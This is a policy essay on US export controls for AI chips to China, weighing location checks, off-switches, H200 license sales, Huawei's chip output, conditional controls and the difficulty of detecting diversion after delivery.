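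CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* argues that Beijing will present even limited tracking as American overreach and use it to promote Chinese chips. If Nvidia lost sales as a result, it would have less money for research and Huawei would have more. Chinese programmers would adapt their software to Huawei's chips, making it easier to do without Nvidia. The threat of cutting off a buyer's supply, which backs most license conditions, would also deter fewer companies.

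Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are already moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese suppliers, according to a Reuters report of December 2 quoted in Slashdot's *US Curbs Push Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance From Nvidia To Local Chips* (2026). Tencent is considering moving as much as half. But the companies are reacting mainly to the new limits on renting chips abroad, so the report is better evidence of what happens when Washington withholds computing power than of how much a location check would reduce sales.

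The United States still has a hold on Chinese AI companies. Moonshot warned that without overseas computing power, the time between its major models could grow from six months to more than a year. Tencent's president said of the rental rule, "It sets everyone back in China." The companies would have less reason to complain if Chinese chips were already a good substitute.

### Countries that depend on American permission

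Governments friendly to Washington have a related worry, that it could cut them off. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the June 2026 directive on Anthropic's models showed that a supplier's government can withdraw access within days, even from allies. Their paper is about models, and chips are harder to withdraw. A country that has installed Nvidia's chips can keep running them if Washington stops further exports, although it may lose updates and spare parts. A compulsory off-switch would let Washington take away the chips' computing power almost as quickly as it took away the models.

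CSIS compares the problem to buyers' concerns about the F-35 fighter jet. It says that Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying the jet, partly because they feared American control through its software. The Pentagon denied in 2025 that the F-35 had a kill switch, but countries that own the jet still depend on American updates and parts. CSIS also lists rising costs among the reasons, so the example doesn't show that fear of American control alone was enough to lose a sale.

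CSIS expects chipmakers in Europe and Israel to benefit if American chips become less trusted. That seems optimistic for the next few years, because a country that wants to train large models can't easily replace Nvidia. A country that only wants to run existing models has more choice. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller countries negotiate guarantees of access, keep control of the systems they run models on and share computing power within their regions. A written promise not to disable chips without notice would be of some use to these countries, though a later administration could break it.

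### What could reassure a buyer?

Chipmakers could ease this suspicion by publishing how a location check works, including its source code, so that buyers can inspect the program and compile it themselves. Nvidia already publishes part of the software that connects its chips to the Linux operating system, but much of the firmware remains closed. With open code, buyers could confirm that the check sends nothing unexpected, but they still couldn't tell whether the silicon matches the design.

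The check can also be designed to reveal very little. In a delay measurement, the chip sends out only its signature on a random number, and a buyer could set its firewall to block everything else. Suppose the signature is 64 bytes long, each chip replies once a day, and a malicious chip could replace the whole signature with stolen data. A cluster of 10,000 chips would leak 640 kilobytes a day, and copying the 671 gigabytes of DeepSeek's V3 model would take almost 2,900 years. But a 32-byte encryption key would fit in a single reply. Engineers could prevent most of this leakage by using a signature method that permits only one valid answer to each number, because the chip could not then vary its answer to hide a message.

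The location of a lawful buyer's chips is hardly a secret, since the license application normally says who will receive them. Location checks can therefore probably be made acceptable to many honest buyers outside China. Open code can't make an off-switch acceptable in the same way, because buyers fear the switch's intended use.

Independent testing would help reassure buyers about the hardware. CSIS wants the US standards agency, NIST, to review chip security features before Congress makes them compulsory. That might satisfy a buyer in Norway, but Beijing would have reason to object. In 2014 NIST stopped recommending a method of generating random numbers after leaked documents suggested that the NSA had built a backdoor into it. A laboratory that the buyer and seller chose together would be more convincing, especially if it picked chips at random from those delivered.

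Britain tried something similar with Huawei's telecom equipment. From 2010, Huawei paid for a center in Banbury where staff with British security clearances examined its products under government supervision. In 2019 the center's oversight board reported serious flaws and said it could give only limited assurance about the long-term risks. British officials did not think the Chinese state had caused the flaws. The next year, Britain ordered phone companies to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, after new American sanctions made it unclear where Huawei would get its chips.

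## Should chips be sold under safeguards or withheld?

American policy in 2026 combines both approaches. BIS normally refuses licenses to send Nvidia's newest chips to China, but it has approved sales of the older H200 with conditions. Most people on both sides agree that China shouldn't get the best chips. They disagree about how much the second-best ones would help China and whether the conditions still have any effect after delivery.

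### The case for controlled sales

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), gave the official reason for the new H200 policy in the bureau's January 2026 announcement. He said that sales under controlled conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem."

Supporters of selling the chips reason that Chinese developers who keep buying from Nvidia will keep writing software for CUDA, and that moving it to another platform takes time and money. ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank, saw a chance "to keep China on the hook" while demand for the H200 was strong. Nvidia could spend the revenue on research, and Huawei would have fewer customers. ITIF therefore opposed the government's plan to take a cut of the sales, since the plan would make American chips less competitive.

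Nvidia spoke of supporting "high paying jobs and manufacturing in America" (Washington Examiner, *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended the policy after the Megaspeed disclosures, saying on November 20, 2026, that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" (PBS News, *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026).

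The argument's weakest premise is that Beijing will let Chinese companies remain dependent on American chips. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, had wanted Nvidia to compete with Huawei for Chinese customers. But Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, notes that Sacks himself said China was "rejecting" the H200 and outsmarting the American strategy. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, cite reports that Beijing approved some imports only if the buyer also bought a minimum of Chinese chips, under a "70:30" rule. They expect the H200 to serve as a stopgap while Chinese factories expand.

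Nvidia would still benefit somewhat from a few more years of Chinese programmers using CUDA, but the benefit is limited if the Chinese government decides how many Nvidia chips they may buy and intends to replace those chips.

The claim about research money is also weak, at least for Nvidia. The company's revenue grew by about 65 percent in the fiscal year to January 2026, even though American and then Chinese restrictions blocked most of its AI chip sales to China that year. Its $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter to October 2026 equaled less than 5 percent of its $57 billion total revenue in the same quarter a year earlier. The money would matter more to AMD, which is much smaller.

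Selling H200s to China doesn't necessarily take customers from Huawei. Huawei can currently sell nearly every AI chip it makes, so an imported H200 mostly adds to China's computing power. That would change if Huawei had chips it couldn't sell.

### The case for withholding them

Opposition to the sales is unusually bipartisan. In January 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for its Republican chairman's bill to restrict chip exports, despite White House opposition (Roll Call, 2026). At the Senate hearing on December 3, the Republican Tim Scott said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut." Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, said she had not met a single American who wanted China's military to use American AI technology against the United States, according to the transcript published by Hendrix.

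Former officials and executives have used stronger language. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, said H200 sales would "supercharge" China's military modernization, according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026). Dmitri Alperovitch, chair of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, called selling cutting-edge chips "the modern equivalent of selling rockets to the Soviets," according to Bloomberg Law's *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Bloomberg in January 2026 that the policy was a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Amodei has a commercial interest in restricting sales because Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, while Nvidia has a commercial interest in allowing them.

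David Feith, a former Trump administration official, makes the fullest argument for withholding chips in *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026). He told the Senate Banking Committee in June that China has excellent engineers, plenty of energy and a government willing to spend, but lacks computing power. He therefore thinks the United States should not sell it any. He supports the AI Overwatch Act, which would make the Commerce Department notify Congress before approving sensitive chip licenses.

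The second argument for withholding chips is that a Chinese buyer's promises about how it will use them are hard to verify. Tang and Tran call verification "structurally very difficult" because the buyer can move the chips after import, hide the real user behind a shell company, or use them for work that is both civilian and military.

One objection to withholding chips is that China gets them anyway. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips supplied about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2025. Feith cites a Reuters report that two universities close to China's military had bought Super Micro servers despite being on the Entity List. A military laboratory that needs a few hundred chips can probably get them whatever BIS decides.

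Legal sales could still greatly increase China's supply of AI chips. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the January policy would allow China to buy just under a million H200s, more than twice as many as the comparable chips Chinese factories would make in 2026. Smugglers took several years to bring in an estimated 660,000 H100-equivalents. Withholding chips is therefore a poor way to keep them from every military user, but it can limit the size of China's AI industry as a whole.

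### How many chips can Huawei make?

If Huawei could soon supply China by itself, withholding the H200 would do little but give Huawei the market. That was reportedly part of the White House's reasoning. A letter from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) quotes press reports that officials expected Huawei to be able to make "a few million" of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026. Officials had also found that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system performed as well as Nvidia's NVL72.

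Other estimates are far lower. Kessler himself told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, according to Zafar's *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*. Feith cites IFP's estimate that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s in 2026, while American companies would make the equivalent of 6.89 million. An Ascend 910C is roughly a third as fast as a B300, so two million of them would equal about 670,000 B300s, which is still about four times IFP's highest figure.

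The CloudMatrix comparison is misleading for a similar reason. Huawei's system matches Nvidia's by using 384 chips instead of 72, more than five times as many. China can spare the extra electricity this takes, but it is short of chips.

IFP and Feith both favor strict controls, but evidence from Chinese companies supports their view that chips are scarce. Feith notes that leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have described limited access to advanced chips as their main constraint. In August 2025, the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried and failed to train a new model on Huawei's chips and had gone back to Nvidia's for training.

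The Chinese developer Zhipu said in January 2026 that it had trained an image model entirely on Huawei hardware. Chinese chips can evidently train a useful model, but there aren't enough of them to replace Nvidia's across the industry. A large increase in Huawei's output would weaken the case for withholding American chips more than any diplomatic promise could.

### Do controls make China self-reliant?

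Some critics think the controls defeat their own purpose. Steinfeld, in *Chips, China and Choke Points*, accepts the government's goal of slowing Chinese AI but calls many of its actions "actively counterproductive." The controls reduce American designers' sales and give Chinese companies a reason to invest in domestic suppliers they would otherwise have ignored. Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) quotes Chinese experts making a similar prediction, though the Chinese state owns the newspaper and has an interest in Washington believing it.

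The critics are right that withholding chips shifts Chinese demand to Huawei. Jensen Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of China's advanced chip market had fallen from 95 percent to zero. Companies that once bought only from Nvidia now have to help make Huawei's chips usable by finding faults and adapting their software. American officials have also underestimated Huawei before. Turkel recalls in *AI, National Security, and the Global Technology Race* that the Commerce Department doubted Huawei could make 7-nanometer phone chips at scale, yet the company sold at least 30 million phones containing them.

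Feith replies that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American controls, and that its drive for self-reliance began long before the chip rules. He says that loosening the controls "would subsidize" Chinese chipmaking. His examples show that China would have tried to replace Nvidia even without the controls, but not that it would have tried as hard or as soon.

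Withholding chips creates customers for Huawei, but withholding chipmaking machines limits how many chips Huawei can sell them. Steinfeld describes how American suppliers stopped installing equipment in Chinese factories and withdrew their workers within days of the October 2022 rule, and he accepts that the controls have significantly affected China's chip industry. Feith's best example of success is the effort since 2019 to keep the most advanced Dutch lithography machines out of China.

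The worst combination for the United States would be to withhold chips but sell the machines that make them. Feith fears something close to this, because Chinese factories still buy enormous amounts of chipmaking equipment from Japan, the Netherlands and American companies' foreign plants.

The H200 decision is a partial test of whether loosening the controls would slow China's drive for self-sufficiency in chips. When Washington began to allow sales, Beijing restricted imports, and Tang and Tran found no sign that the policy was changing China's plans. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* notes that earlier licensed trade earned American companies revenue but also helped Chinese companies develop some competing products.

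The controls have therefore probably sped up Chinese self-reliance, but selling chips now is unlikely to slow it much. The critics' argument supports caution about new controls more than it supports lifting existing ones.

### The cost to allies

Turkel supports controls on China but thinks broad controls alienate friendly countries. When the AI Diffusion Rule put only 18 countries in its most trusted group, Latvia, Estonia and Lithuania complained that it risked "creating artificial divisions in the EU Single Market." Countries that couldn't get enough American chips might also turn to Huawei.

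Supporters of denial can reply that this was a fault of one rule, which BIS stopped enforcing before its main limits took effect. The United States can refuse to sell chips to China without limiting sales to Latvia. Huawei also currently has few chips to spare for foreign buyers.

The problem is harder to avoid with chipmaking machines, since American controls depend on Dutch and Japanese cooperation. The MATCH Act would press those governments to adopt similar restrictions, and Feith says Washington could use its authority over foreign products made with American technology if they refused. The measure is the most likely to slow Huawei, but this pressure also makes it the most likely to anger allies. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 36 votes to 8, according to the Foundation for American Innovation.

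### Conditional export controls

As a compromise, Tao Burga of IFP proposes in rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* that export limits be looser for chips that are harder to smuggle or misuse. This would give chipmakers a commercial reason to add security features and could let honest buyers in countries such as Malaysia get more chips.

Burga wanted to change the AI Diffusion Rule's license-free allowance of about 1,700 H100s a year per company. His proposal would work as follows:

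1. BIS would cut the limit to 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s, for companies in countries it suspected of diversion or trusted less.
2. A chipmaker could apply for a "High Security" certificate for a chip model. It would have to show that the chip could report whether it had moved to a banned country, or that it would become much less useful there.
3. The chip would also have to resist tampering or reveal it.
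4. Buyers of certified chips would keep the old limit of 1,700.
5. Exporters would have to report any successful attack on the security features, and BIS could withdraw the certificate.

Burga points to a precedent from 2016, when BIS exempted data from normal export restrictions if the sender encrypted it well enough. The large American cloud companies now offer and advertise storage that meets the standard.

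The lower limit would hinder smuggling less than it seems to. A smuggler who wanted 10,000 chips would need 50 shell companies instead of six. Burga says a shell company can cost as little as a few thousand dollars, so 50 might cost $250,000, while the chips would cost about $250 million. The extra companies would help mainly by giving investigators more chances to notice something.

Certification would do more, because a smuggled chip would no longer pass its location check. BIS could exempt chips with reliable location checks, at least in modest quantities, from the November 2026 rule's new license requirement for the five countries. That would ease the burden on honest operators there and leave BIS with fewer applications to review.

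But Burga would not use conditional controls to sell to China or Russia, because he thinks a determined government could defeat the security features. His proposal is a good way to manage sales to Malaysia, but it does not support the H200 sales to China.

### Can Washington find a failure and reverse it?

Much of the dispute depends on what would happen if a buyer broke its promises. Safeguards are more useful if the United States can learn of a breach early enough to undo the damage.

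A rented service is the easiest to stop. Tang and Tran note that cloud providers can in principle cut off access in real time. The customer keeps any model it has already trained but gets no more computing power. A sold chip keeps working until it fails or becomes obsolete, and nobody can recall know-how or a copied model.

Suppose BIS licenses Nvidia to sell 75,000 H200s to a Chinese cloud company, which promises to keep out military users. The company then rents some of the chips to a front for a weapons institute. No chip leaves the building, so a location check would not detect the violation.

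Nvidia would be unlikely to notice if its H200s in China went to unauthorized users. Its general counsel, Tim Teter, told House investigators that he wasn't aware of the company checking inside China that authorized customers were using the chips, according to AsiaOne's *Takeaways from Nvidia lawyer's testimony on China chip sales* (2026), a Reuters story about a transcript released on December 7. He also said Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring tool, wasn't well suited to chips of the H200's generation.

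The license terms may not require much more. Teter said he had helped negotiate them at Kessler's request and had sent drafts to ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. He then passed their concerns and proposed changes to US officials. Buyers who can influence the terms are unlikely to propose surprise inspections, though it is sensible to ask whether they can follow a rule.

BIS is no better placed to catch the front company. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told Congress in July that his enforcement staff had "more cases and leads than they can handle." BIS had 25 enforcement officials abroad to cover all controlled goods, and he wanted 65. Even with 65, BIS could not enter a Chinese data center without Beijing's cooperation. He reported that BIS's penalties had risen from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. The increase should make American exporters more careful, but it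 has little effect on a Chinese buyer that already has its chips.

The United States would then have to rely on intelligence, a leak or a whistleblower, any of which could take months or years. Megaspeed was an easier case because its data centers were in Malaysia, where Nvidia could send staff. Even so, Nvidia took it on as a customer in 2023 and didn't block it until about two years later. Teter said that he called for the block in October 2025, after an unsatisfactory inspection, while the US government says Nvidia blocked Megaspeed that June.

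That would be far too slow to stop a large training run. At 40 percent of their 16-bit speed, 75,000 H200s perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations a day, so they would reach the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 39 days.

If BIS discovered the front, it could block future sales but couldn't switch off the chips. How much computing power the company ended up with would depend on how it had obtained the chips. The table assumes that BIS finds out after six months and that a chip is useful for four years.

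| Arrangement | What BIS could stop after six months | Computing power the company would get in total |
|---|---|---|
| All 75,000 chips delivered at once | Future sales | 300,000 chip-years |
| 25,000 chips delivered every six months | The second and third deliveries | 100,000 chip-years |
| 75,000 chips rented from an American operator abroad | The whole service | 37,500 chip-years |

Delivering everything at once gives the company eight times as much computing power as renting would. Splitting the order costs Nvidia little and reduces the loss by two thirds, but only if someone can check the data center before the second delivery. Renting also makes detection easier, because the operator can see how many chips each customer uses and can answer an American subpoena. A front customer might still fool the operator.

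BIS should therefore judge such a sale as if any user in China could have the chips. A sale might pass that test if, for example, Huawei had so many chips that 75,000 more made no difference. In late 2026, with Huawei's output low and Beijing already limiting purchases, the gain in American influence looks too small to justify this sale. A licensed rental from an American operator would be a better compromise. It would give the Chinese company computing power and earn revenue for American firms, and Washington could still end it.
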